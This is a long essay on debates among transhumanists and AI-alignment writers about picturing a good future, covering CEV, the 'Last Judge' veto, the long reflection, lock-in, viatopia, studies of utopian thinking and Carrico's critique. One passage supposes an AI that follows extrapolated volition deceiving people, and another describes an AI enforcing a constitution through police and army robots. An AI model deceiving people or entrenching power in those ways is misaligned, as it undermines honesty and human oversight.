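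Yudkowsky's hardest example was infants. A six-month-old has no plan to become an adult human, because that idea comes from its genes and its parents. An AI that extrapolated only the infant's own wishes might turn it into a vastly more capable infant that never grew up in any sense we would recognize, and the parents would have no say. Yudkowsky opposed this, but he could imagine a later civilization asking who he was to judge, and he didn't want the starting rules to settle the matter.

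Christian Rovner, who discussed the proposal with Yudkowsky, was uncomfortable with letting a majority coerce anyone. Yudkowsky asked if Rovner wanted a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner replied, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky admitted that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a starting procedure that allowed coercion. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but he was no longer sure. He thought starting with the collective was more cautious, since people could move from a collective start to an individual one but not the other way around.

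This argument works only if a collective start stays reversible, and Yudkowsky described a case in which it might not. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might pass a rule that anyone with computing power can do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. They might also vote to exclude the other 20% from all later decisions, who would then have no way to vote themselves back in. He called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

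There is a hatch on both sides. An individual start closes it immediately, while a collective start closes it only if the majority wants that. Yudkowsky's choice is therefore better for someone who thinks most people are decent, but someone who expects to be in the 20% has good reason to prefer an individual start. However, an individual start might not help the tortured minds unless the programmers had thought to count beings who didn't exist yet.

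### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky wouldn't write a rule against the selfish majority, because he thought that adjusting the procedure until it gave the right answer would make it a farce. But he did consider having a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, inspect the extrapolated outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI started for good.

Yudkowsky asked his readers whether they would like to be the judge who decides whether to shut the AI down. The judge might see weeping parents whose infants have gone their own way, and read a wise philosophical defense of the policy. A judge who defers to the extrapolation because it knows more will approve anything, while one who trusts their own reaction may reject something the extrapolation has learned and they haven't. Yudkowsky also admitted that he wouldn't want al-Qaeda's programmers to have a judge who could shut the AI down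 after discovering that everybody ends up an atheist.

He hoped it would help to follow a general safety rule of trusting nothing until you see that it works better than you do. People would compare how well the AI checks its own work with how well they can check it, rather than relying on whether they liked the outcome. This is sensible, but people can only score the AI on questions whose answers they can verify, and they can't verify the answer to the question about the weeping parents.

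A veto also lets the programmers steer the outcome if they can try again after using it. Yudkowsky said that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," but he would allow only about three attempts, which he equated to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He considered anyone who needed sixteen incompetent. If one reasonable procedure in ten would produce a future the programmers especially like, and they veto everything else, they get their way 10% of the time with one attempt, 27% with three and 81% with sixteen.

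His fallback plans have the same problem. If CEV failed, he suggested extrapolating an idealized human with "an initial push toward altruism", or an imaginary civilization of people in the top 1% for niceness. These may be good ideas, but both depend on his view that altruism and niceness are good.

*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, would accept some judgments of this kind from the start. It objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", meaning that only what people would want restrains the AI. If an AI following CEV concluded that idealized humans approve of well-meant deception, it would deceive people. The paper proposes a fixed floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that they make almost any goal easier to achieve. That is a good reason to want an honest AI in most cases. But a floor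 that no volition can override also applies when people would, on reflection, prefer a kind lie, so it decides that question for them.

### Putting the decision off

In 2004, Goertzel described a more patient approach, which he called "Cautious Developmentalism". People would keep human life basically as it is and allow only slow, careful research into the technologies that could transform it. In the most extreme version, they would let future generations decide how to approach the change, and the present generation would only have to work out how to set this course.

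The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord later promoted a similar idea, the "long reflection". They imagined a stable world, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life is and what the best society would be before they commit to an answer. Unlike in CEV, real people do the thinking, so they can object along the way. The long reflection therefore meets Hibbard's wish for continuing interaction and partly provides the discussion that Goertzel thought no institution could lead.

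But somebody has to keep the world stable while everyone else reflects, and that creates a danger of lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill adopted a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which a feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome goes from being quite uncertain to having a much smaller set of likely possibilities. The feature can still change after that. With Ada, Ben and Cleo, all three futures are possible until somebody chooses a rule, and afterwards only one is. Choosing the rule therefore locks in the outcome, even though nobody has yet settled the galaxy or decided to stay at home. Similarly, MacAskill included values that "contain a recipe" for how they may change among those that might persist.

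MacAskill's clearest example of a mechanism is a government that wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AI to understand and enforce the constitution, gives it control over the police and the army's robots, and stores copies of it in several places. As the working versions learn and change, officials reload the original to check that its successors still have the same goals. He compared this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

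Procedures that seem neutral can have equally lasting effects. MacAskill considered how people might divide up the stars, whether on a first-come, first-served basis, by auction, or by some principled scheme. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets them first can keep them indefinitely. An auction would then give a permanent advantage to whoever is rich when it is held.

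Lock-in can also begin with fairly little power. Suppose a world government is secure for ten years and uses them to make itself secure for the next twenty, then forty, and so on. MacAskill called this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one period to the next. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in each period, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them, or 10,230 years. If the risk halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever.

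The guardians of a long reflection would start in this position, with the power to prevent catastrophe, a good reason to keep that power, and plenty of time.

### Viatopia and its critics

MacAskill, a moral philosopher, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he has "no clue" what a good future society looks like. In January 2026 he proposed aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) compared this approach to that of lost travelers who don't know where to go but can see that they should climb to higher ground.

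MacAskill contrasted viatopia with utopianism, which he rejected because every generation's perfect society has looked awful to its descendants, and with Popper's advice to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. He thought Popper's advice wouldn't tell people what to put first when superintelligence brought many huge problems at once. The long reflection is one possible viatopia, though MacAskill no longer assumed that it had to be long, since superintelligent AIs could do an enormous amount of thinking quickly. A shorter reflection would be safer if it meant less time under guardians, but relying on AIs to do the thinking brings back CEV's difficulty of trusting a machine's reasoning about what people should want.

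MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs begins with things that would help a society whatever it wanted, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions for choosing well, such as keeping many futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win. Not everyone would want all of these. Goertzel had described a position he called Human Preservationism, which would forbid people to stop being human even if they all wanted to. He knew of no serious transhumanist who held it, but anyone who did would see keeping many futures possible as a threat.

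A footnote to the essay defines viatopia more precisely, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If that outcome is worth 100 and a worthless one 0, a society with a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0 qualifies, because its expected value is 60. A society certain to get exactly 50 also qualifies, even though it has no options left. The forum post *Why viatopia is important* quotes an earlier description by MacAskill in which keeping many futures open is part of the idea. Under the numerical definition, openness matters only if it raises the expected value.

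Expected value also depends on how bad the bad futures are. A society with a 70% chance of a future worth 100 and a 30% chance of one worth −100 has an expected value of 40, so it fails. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a critic argued that people's descendants will change themselves so much that we should expect the future to be neutral on average. Moorhouse, who wrote part of MacAskill's series on the subject, acknowledged that the series leaves out negative futures and said this was to keep the argument focused.

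David Mathers, commenting on the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogy of the travelers is a fair answer for part of MacAskill's list, because most people can see that avoiding a nuclear war keeps their options open, but it doesn't show how to arrange debate so that better arguments win. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. He thought that solving this would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy, convincing enough for everybody to accept. Viatopia therefore leaves Goertzel's earlier question of who defines "wiser" unanswered.

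Hibbard's worry that people's wishes won't converge is less of a problem for viatopia, because a society in which many moral views flourish doesn't need them to merge. MacAskill hoped that people with different values could gain by trading. One commenter, Simon, went further, suggesting that markets might be the best path to viatopia, provided governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects.

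Ord objected that markets without failures guarantee only a result in which no one can gain unless somebody else loses. That condition can hold even if one person has a wonderful life and eight billion are miserable. Markets can also reach the best result, but only after governments redistribute wealth, possibly on a huge scale, and Ord thought the redistribution would often contribute more to that result than the markets would. Simon agreed that redistribution was essential. So the outcome of this procedure also depends heavily on what people start with.

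Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power. MacAskill had discussed it at length five months earlier as one of the main routes to lock-in, but it is still strange to leave it off the list. Tristan Katz, another reader, thought the priority was to delay superintelligence until people could make it safe. He worried that publishing a positive vision without that warning would mislead people.

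The last item on MacAskill's list is enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the structures of viatopia. He needs this because a society that keeps every option open also keeps open the option of letting a dictator take over. But the same stability protects any mistakes in the structures. If people later decide that their way of settling disagreements is bad, they will have to use it to decide whether to replace it.

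## What a shared picture of the future does to a movement

Katz's worry about viatopia was that present-day readers might mistake a hopeful vision for a safe plan. The early transhumanists had also disagreed about how such visions affect people. Some thought a picture of a wonderful future gave people a reason to join the movement and keep working, while others thought it gave them something to quarrel over or a pleasant substitute for work. Yudkowsky saw some truth in both views.

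*The Singularitarian Principles* includes the Apotheosis, Yudkowsky's hope that every human being would go on growing without end, which he called the "Grand Prize". He wrote that 150,000 people die every day, and that he could face this, along with child abuse, torture and poverty, because he was working to stop all of it permanently. He wished that unhappy people everywhere could know that somebody was working on it. He added that such a future could never be a promise.

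He wanted this hope to appeal to selfish people as well as altruists, and he thought even the selfish might enjoy upgrading everyone else to godhood as much as being gods themselves. But Singularitarians didn't have to hold this hope. They could imagine almost any future if they met a much weaker condition in his definition of the term, which was that they be willing to share whatever fate they expected for most of humanity. Someone who expected extinction could belong if she accepted that she would die too, but someone who wanted to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind could not.

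Yudkowsky also thought that what Singularitarians imagined about the future should hardly affect what they did. One might expect rapid economic growth that ends hunger, another might expect a private universe for every human, and a third might think prediction is pointless. He thought all three should divide their efforts in about the same way. That is reasonable for these three, because each thinks a singularity is better than none. But someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everybody unless its designers take great care has a reason to go more slowly. Yudkowsky himself later came to expect this, and it changed his plans completely, more than his beliefs about how good the future could be ever had.

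### From a warning about fun to Fun Theory

By 2004 Yudkowsky worried that talking about ideal futures used up people's attention. In the CEV paper, he warned that arguing about what a Friendly AI should want is "easy, fun, and distracting", and compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution. He also said that people talk about why they want to fly to London because that is easier than explaining how a Boeing 747 works. He thought the hardest problem was designing a goal system that wouldn't wipe out humanity by accident, and that choosing something nice for the AI to do was only moderately hard.

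A small calculation shows why the order of work might matter. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of solving the technical problems and, if it does, a 50% chance of choosing a good goal, so its overall chance of success is 5%. Raising the chance of choosing a good goal to 60% brings the total to 6%, while raising the chance of solving the technical problems to 20% brings it to 10%. The advantage disappears if the technical work is so difficult that the same effort barely improves the chance of solving it. Yudkowsky conceded that a project can fail just as easily on the last step, and that most successful revolutions had failed there.

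A few years later he wrote at length about enjoyable futures in his Fun Theory essays, which he published on a blog between December 2008 and January 2009. He took up George Orwell's complaint that writers can't invent a utopia where anyone would want to live. He thought that if nobody could imagine a future worth living in, people would lose the motivation to work for one. Opponents of longer lifespans were already asking what people would do all day, and he wanted an answer.

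The question is harder if people can rewrite their own minds. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, one character makes himself fascinated by carving table legs and fills a warehouse with them. He is never bored, but few readers envy him. Yudkowsky answered that a good life needs new experiences that teach a person something and challenges that grow with her abilities. He also objected to the Culture, the utopia in Iain M. Banks's novels, because he disliked the thought of humans as pampered guests in a world run by far greater minds.

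These essays don't contradict the 2004 warning, because in them he was describing a future for people to hope for, not writing goals for an AI. But another essay in the series, "Eutopia is Scary", makes the project harder by returning to his 2004 claim that even a good future would partly horrify us. If so, a picture that attracts recruits because everything in it is agreeable is probably inaccurate, and an accurate one would put many of them off.

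Nick Bostrom avoided some of this difficulty by leaving out institutions. In his "Letter from Utopia" (2008), a possible future self writes to a present-day human. It asks for longer life, greater mental powers and deeper well-being, and says that words can't convey what its own life is like. Bostrom describes no laws, owners or rulers for political factions to disagree about, but he still rejects the view that people should stay as they are.

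Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is much less of an advertisement. He assumes that everything has gone well and asks what would be left for people to do if machines could do everything better, including raising children and choosing presents. He suggests that pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, and purposes that people adopt or inherit from their culture could still make life good. Readers who want a reason to work for the future may find some of this discouraging, because that work is among the things they would lose.

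### Experiments on imagining an ideal society

Psychologists have tested whether pictures of a better society make people more active, though not on transhumanists. *Functions of Utopia* (Fernando, Burden and colleagues, 2018) started from the sociologist Ruth Levitas's idea that a utopia can make people want to change their society, make them critical of it, or let them escape into a daydream.

One experiment involved 201 Americans recruited online. Three groups spent a few minutes describing their ideal society, and a fourth wrote nothing. Everyone then rated how much they wanted to do things like donate money or volunteer for social change. On a seven-point scale, the groups that had described a utopia averaged 4.76 and the fourth group 4.34, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Those who had described a utopia were also less satisfied with their society and less inclined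 to call it fair, but they were no more interested in daydreaming.

The comparison group had no writing task, so writing about anything might have had the same effect. The next experiment, with 197 people, fixed this by having the comparison groups describe an ordinary day or their present society. People who described a utopia were again more willing to act than the comparison groups, but not if they had described present society first. This may be because thinking about the ideal first makes the present look worse, while thinking about it last leaves people feeling satisfied.

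Both experiments measured only what people said they wanted to do, shortly after they finished writing. They were also rather small. Fernando and colleagues calculated that studies of this size had a 56% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. If the true effect was that size, two such experiments would both detect it only about 31% of the time (0.56 × 0.56).

Later results have been weaker. In *What could be?*, Lizzio-Wilson, Thomas and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which 1,078 people thought about economic inequality, climate change or gun laws. Describing a future in which the problem was solved had few significant effects compared with thinking about the present. The researchers then looked only at the 509 people who had described such a future. About 72% rated it as desirable, good for others, fairly imaginative and possible, and these people were the most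 willing to take political action, averaging 4.31 out of 7. The remaining 28% rated theirs as neutral or bad, and averaged 3.45 and 3.26 respectively.

This comparison can't show that a better picture makes people more active, because Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues didn't choose who imagined what. People who were already committed to a cause may have found it easier to imagine winning. The comparison does show that people asked for a utopia don't always produce one.

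The results may also be weak because a hopeful picture has two opposite effects on people's motivation to act. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, by Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, reports two experiments on climate action, with 413 and 440 people. As Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues summarize them, imagining an ideal future raised hope but reduced fear. Hope and fear both encourage action, so the two effects can cancel out. Lizzio-Wilson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which utopian thinking left climate activists less exhausted but no more likely to act. That could still help a movement if its members stay in it longer, but a single session can't show whether they do.

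Pictures of the future also affect people differently. *Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of showing people either attractive or frightening descriptions of the future climate. The attractive ones could discourage action among people who doubted that governments or groups could achieve much, because these people argued against what they read. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (Geiger, Dwyer and Swim) combined 46 studies and found that hopeful people were somewhat more engaged with climate change. The correlation was 0.18, which accounts for only about 3% of the differences in engagement between people, and it varied with what they were hopeful about.

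In the transhumanists' case, the content of the picture seems to matter more than any of this. *Greens or space invaders* (Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues, 2020) compared a green utopia, which combined human comfort with care for nature, with a sci-fi utopia, which offered ever more leisure and material comfort. People who liked the green utopia tended to become more willing to work for social change, and some acted on it. The sci-fi utopia was associated with low motivation. Most transhumanist visions are closer to the sci-fi utopia, although the Apotheosis is more about growth and the relief of suffering than leisure. People who joined a transhumanist mailing list were also unusual, and may have been inspired by visions that did not inspire most people.

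There is some evidence that imagining a better society can make people want to act, but it is inconsistent, and the evidence on futuristic utopias is discouraging. None of these experiments tested whether people with different utopias work together less well. The best evidence on that question comes from the transhumanists' own disputes.

### A goal that nobody needs to fight over

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky asked members to keep some of their hopes private so that their differences wouldn't divide them. Someone could believe, for instance, that the singularity would bring about their religion's Armageddon, but ideally they would mention it at most once, because Yudkowsky didn't want the movement "turning into a religious war". He also described Singularitarians as people with "shared ulterior motives". If Alice gives Bob money for a project and Bob hires Carol to carry it out, all three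 are pursuing their own goal, and none owes the others gratitude or obedience.

A shared picture of the future could unite the movement only if its members agreed about what to build. In *Principle of Nonsuppression*, a September message to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (1999) quoted the principles of a group called the Transtopians. They hoped to become immortal superintelligences, which was close to his own hope at the time. But they considered conscious AI one of the biggest dangers and wanted to watch AI research closely and curb it if necessary, while Yudkowsky wanted AI as soon as possible because he was afraid of nanotechnology. He warned that if each group sabotaged the other's work, something terrible would get them all. Yet he also wrote that if the Transtopians succeeded in regulating AI, he might have no choice but to push for regulating nanotechnology.

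Although the two sides had similar pictures of the future, they were close to fighting because they disagreed about which technology was likely to kill them first, a question that a shared utopia doesn't settle. Yudkowsky's remedy was a rule against trying to suppress other people's technologies, which became one of the *Principles*. The rule was hard to follow for anyone who believed that a rival's technology would end the world.

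In 2004 he looked for a goal that no faction would have a motive to fight over. Some readers had asked him what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers wrote an AI. His first answer was that it would cover the Solar System with tiny copies of the Qur'an, just as a careless university project might cover it with smiley faces. He added that the university was likely to build one first. He thought people preferred to talk about terrorists because it let them return to shouting about politics.

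Yudkowsky then considered a man named Dennis, who thinks he ought to own the world. He asked his readers what general rule they would like an AI's programmer to follow, and said he would delete their names from any advice before reading it. This means a reader can't ask for the world for herself, and she has no reason to want Dennis to have it, which pushes her towards a rule that treats everyone alike.

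Yudkowsky's thought experiment about careful al-Qaeda programmers extends this test from disagreements about who should be in charge to disagreements about religion. Only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, so the programmers would not be satisfied with an AI that included everyone's present wishes, and they would want it to extrapolate further. Yudkowsky imagined that he and the terrorists would leave open whether to extrapolate as far as wishes that nobody alive could understand. He thought that as long as the people behind such projects didn't know whether they had anything to fight over, they could agree not to care.

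The truce depends on neither side knowing whose values a fair extrapolation would favor. Suppose each side values getting its own way at 1 and the other side's way at 0. Each is 90% sure that the extrapolation will vindicate it, so each expects 0.9 from cooperating. If they race instead, each has a 50% chance of winning, and there is a 20% chance that haste kills everyone, so each expects 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both prefer to cooperate, although they can't both be right about the result. Now suppose the terrorists learn from a reliable forecast that there is a 95% chance everyone will end up an atheist. Cooperating is then worth only 0.05 to them, so they do better by racing.

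An AI that can extrapolate humanity's wishes could make such a forecast. The truce is therefore most secure before anyone has built the AI and least secure just before they switch it on permanently. Yudkowsky's hope that a determined altruist can always find a way to cooperate would hold if the terrorists valued a fair procedure more than the triumph of Islam, but he imagined them as careful and humble without otherwise changing their morals.

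### Hibbard on politics

Hibbard took this part of the paper as advice to ignore politics, and in December 2005 he objected that it didn't tell people what to do instead. He assumed they were meant to send money to the Singularity Institute and hope it built the first AI, which he considered unlikely. He thought that even if it succeeded, the US government would take over the project and threaten the staff with prison if they kept working or published anything.

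Hibbard's evidence was the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. The government ordered him to keep his work secret because it might make foreign codes harder to break. This supports Hibbard's claim that governments step in when they see a threat to national security. But officials withdrew the order in 1978 after Davida and his university protested, and Hibbard acknowledged that they later largely gave up suppressing such research. Political pressure worked here, which is an even better reason not to ignore politics.

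There are two kinds of political argument here. One is about whose values an AI should serve. Yudkowsky had good reason to avoid it, since people could fight over it for years without learning how to build a safe AI. The other is about who may build a powerful AI and under what rules. Building a fair procedure into the AI doesn't settle that question, and people with very different ideas of utopia could campaign together for the same safety rules.

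Yudkowsky had also considered the second kind, and he opposed such rules. In 1999 he warned that pushing for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would produce a law against every advanced technology. Hibbard wanted regulation and a broad public movement to demand it. Neither man's picture of a good future explains this political disagreement. Hibbard didn't expect political action to be easy, though. He predicted that if Yudkowsky's followers entered politics to stop others from building AI, they would probably lose, because voters would be enjoying its benefits.

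### Carrico's criticism

Dale Carrico thought transhumanist visions damaged politics in general. He taught rhetoric at Berkeley and was a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Hughes and Bostrom founded, so he was criticizing people he knew. In *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007), he argued that transhumanists had turned the traditional attributes of God into engineering goals. Omniscience became superintelligence, omnipotence became a vastly extended life, and perfect goodness became limitless abundance.

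Carrico matched each of these with something more ordinary that people have to work out together: reliable knowledge, healthcare that patients freely choose, and a fair share of common wealth. He objected that the grand version makes the ordinary one look unimportant. If tiny machines will soon make everyone rich, there seems little point in arguing about who gets what. *"Technological Immortalism" As Superlativity Discourse* (2007), a post on his blog Amor Mundi, calls this hope "post-political". He also thought that people who identify with imaginary posthumans stop identifying with their neighbors, and that small groups with a shared prophecy tend to become cults.

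Giulio Prisco, an Italian transhumanist, published a defense. He expected people to be able to upload their minds by the end of this century or in the next, probably too late for him, so he had signed up to have his body frozen. He wrote that the possibility of living to see the future gave him "hope, energy and drive". In his reply on the IEET website in November 2007, Carrico said that hardly anyone would disagree with such a general sentiment, and that it was not an answer to any of his charges. He didn't object to people enjoying a private heaven called "the future" as long as they didn't mistake it for science or for democratic debate.

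Prisco's example supports both men. The picture clearly motivated him, but the action he described was a private arrangement for his own survival. That is different from the civic activity that psychologists hoped utopias would encourage, though a person can do both.

Part of this dispute was about tone. In Amor Mundi's *Superlative Church* (2007), Carrico accused Prisco of answering criticism by calling it defamation. Prisco said he had objected only to the insulting tone. Carrico's habit of calling transhumanist organizations "Robot Cults" probably made the dispute worse.

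His argument about democracy is better than his argument about religion. CEV would count everyone's wishes, but an AI would work out the result without actual people having a chance to persuade one another. Yudkowsky could answer that the AI would include such discussions in its extrapolation, and that people would gradually take over by voting. Someone who values taking part in a decision, and not only getting a good one, would still lose something. The comparison with religion gives no evidence about whether superintelligence is possible. A commenter called "Utilitarian" pointed out that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics from similar motives, though only antibiotics work.

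Utilitarian, a commenter on Amor Mundi's *The Superlative Summary* (2007), held views that fit neither side's slogans. He agreed with Carrico that talk of immortality was unrealistic, that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected politics, and that some AI researchers, including Goertzel, had made extreme predictions for years. But he thought that reducing the risk of human extinction deserved more weight than most immediate problems, and he saw nothing religious in the idea of an AI improving itself.

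Another commenter, jimf, worried that such reasoning invites fanaticism. He quoted Bertrand Russell's rule that when being wrong would be utterly disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Utilitarian replied that this rule would stop him from doing almost anything political, because the chance that one person changes a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. But he overlooked that the rule applies only when being wrong would be disastrous. It permits signing a petition that achieves nothing, though it does count against rushing to build a superintelligence because the Apotheosis might follow.

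Lincoln Cannon, a religious transhumanist, also accepted part of the criticism. In *Non-Superlative Religious Ideologies* (2009), he agreed that exaggerated and absolute claims about the future were nonsensical and harmful in practice, but denied that transhumanism depended on them. His position resembles More's distinction between continual improvement and final perfection. Carrico didn't want to give up thinking about the future either. In 2013 he contrasted "The Future", a projection of one group's hopes and fears, with "futurity", the openness that exists because many different people share the present and can still change it. More could have accepted much of this, although he would have given markets a larger role.

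### How deeply the question divided the groups

In the best-documented quarrels, the Extropians argued mainly about markets and the state, Yudkowsky and the Transtopians about which technology to fear, and Yudkowsky and Hibbard about whether a particular design would kill everyone. None of these was simply a dispute between people who wanted a picture of the future and people who did not. The argument over the Sysop came closest, but even there Yudkowsky insisted that he was only making a forecast.

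Opponents also kept working together. Goertzel joined Yudkowsky's institute three years after publishing his rival principle, and Hibbard became a research associate there after years of criticizing it. These moves suggest that the question of whether to describe a good future did not split them into camps. Politics divided the movement more deeply. Bostrom's withdrawn 1997 definition shows how sensitive the Extropians were about politics, and Hughes later tried to bring libertarian and left-wing transhumanists together in his book *Citizen Cyborg*.

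The archives may understate the disagreement. The charter of the Singularitarian list excluded the desirability of the future as a topic, so a lack of quarrels there would be little evidence of what members thought. Messages from the first years of the Extropians list are lost. People who found the subject pointless, or left because of it, would also have written less than those who stayed.

Later accounts can mislead in the opposite direction because they tend to pick the most colorful incidents. In the 2007 discussion, jimf recalled that a member of SL4 had once claimed to have almost destroyed the world by trying to write an AI at Christmas, and that nobody on the list had found this outrageous. He said he wasn't going to look up the message. The story may be accurate, but it is one critic's memory of a three-year-old post, and he used it to describe the beliefs of a whole group. A review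 of *Citizen Cyborg* in The New Atlantis calls the transhumanist factions "somewhat fractious, and occasionally loony", and names Hughes as the founder of the World Transhumanist Association, although Bostrom and Pearce founded it.

Individual transhumanists often described a desirable future while leaving some of its goals open. Yudkowsky wrote about the Apotheosis while insisting that it might not be the ultimate good, and wrote the Fun Theory essays while refusing to program his own ideal into an AI. Bostrom described posthuman life in his letter but did not propose a constitution for it. More was sure which direction to go in but would not name a destination. They disagreed most about which parts of a vision other people should have to accept, and a person could change their mind about that without giving up the vision.
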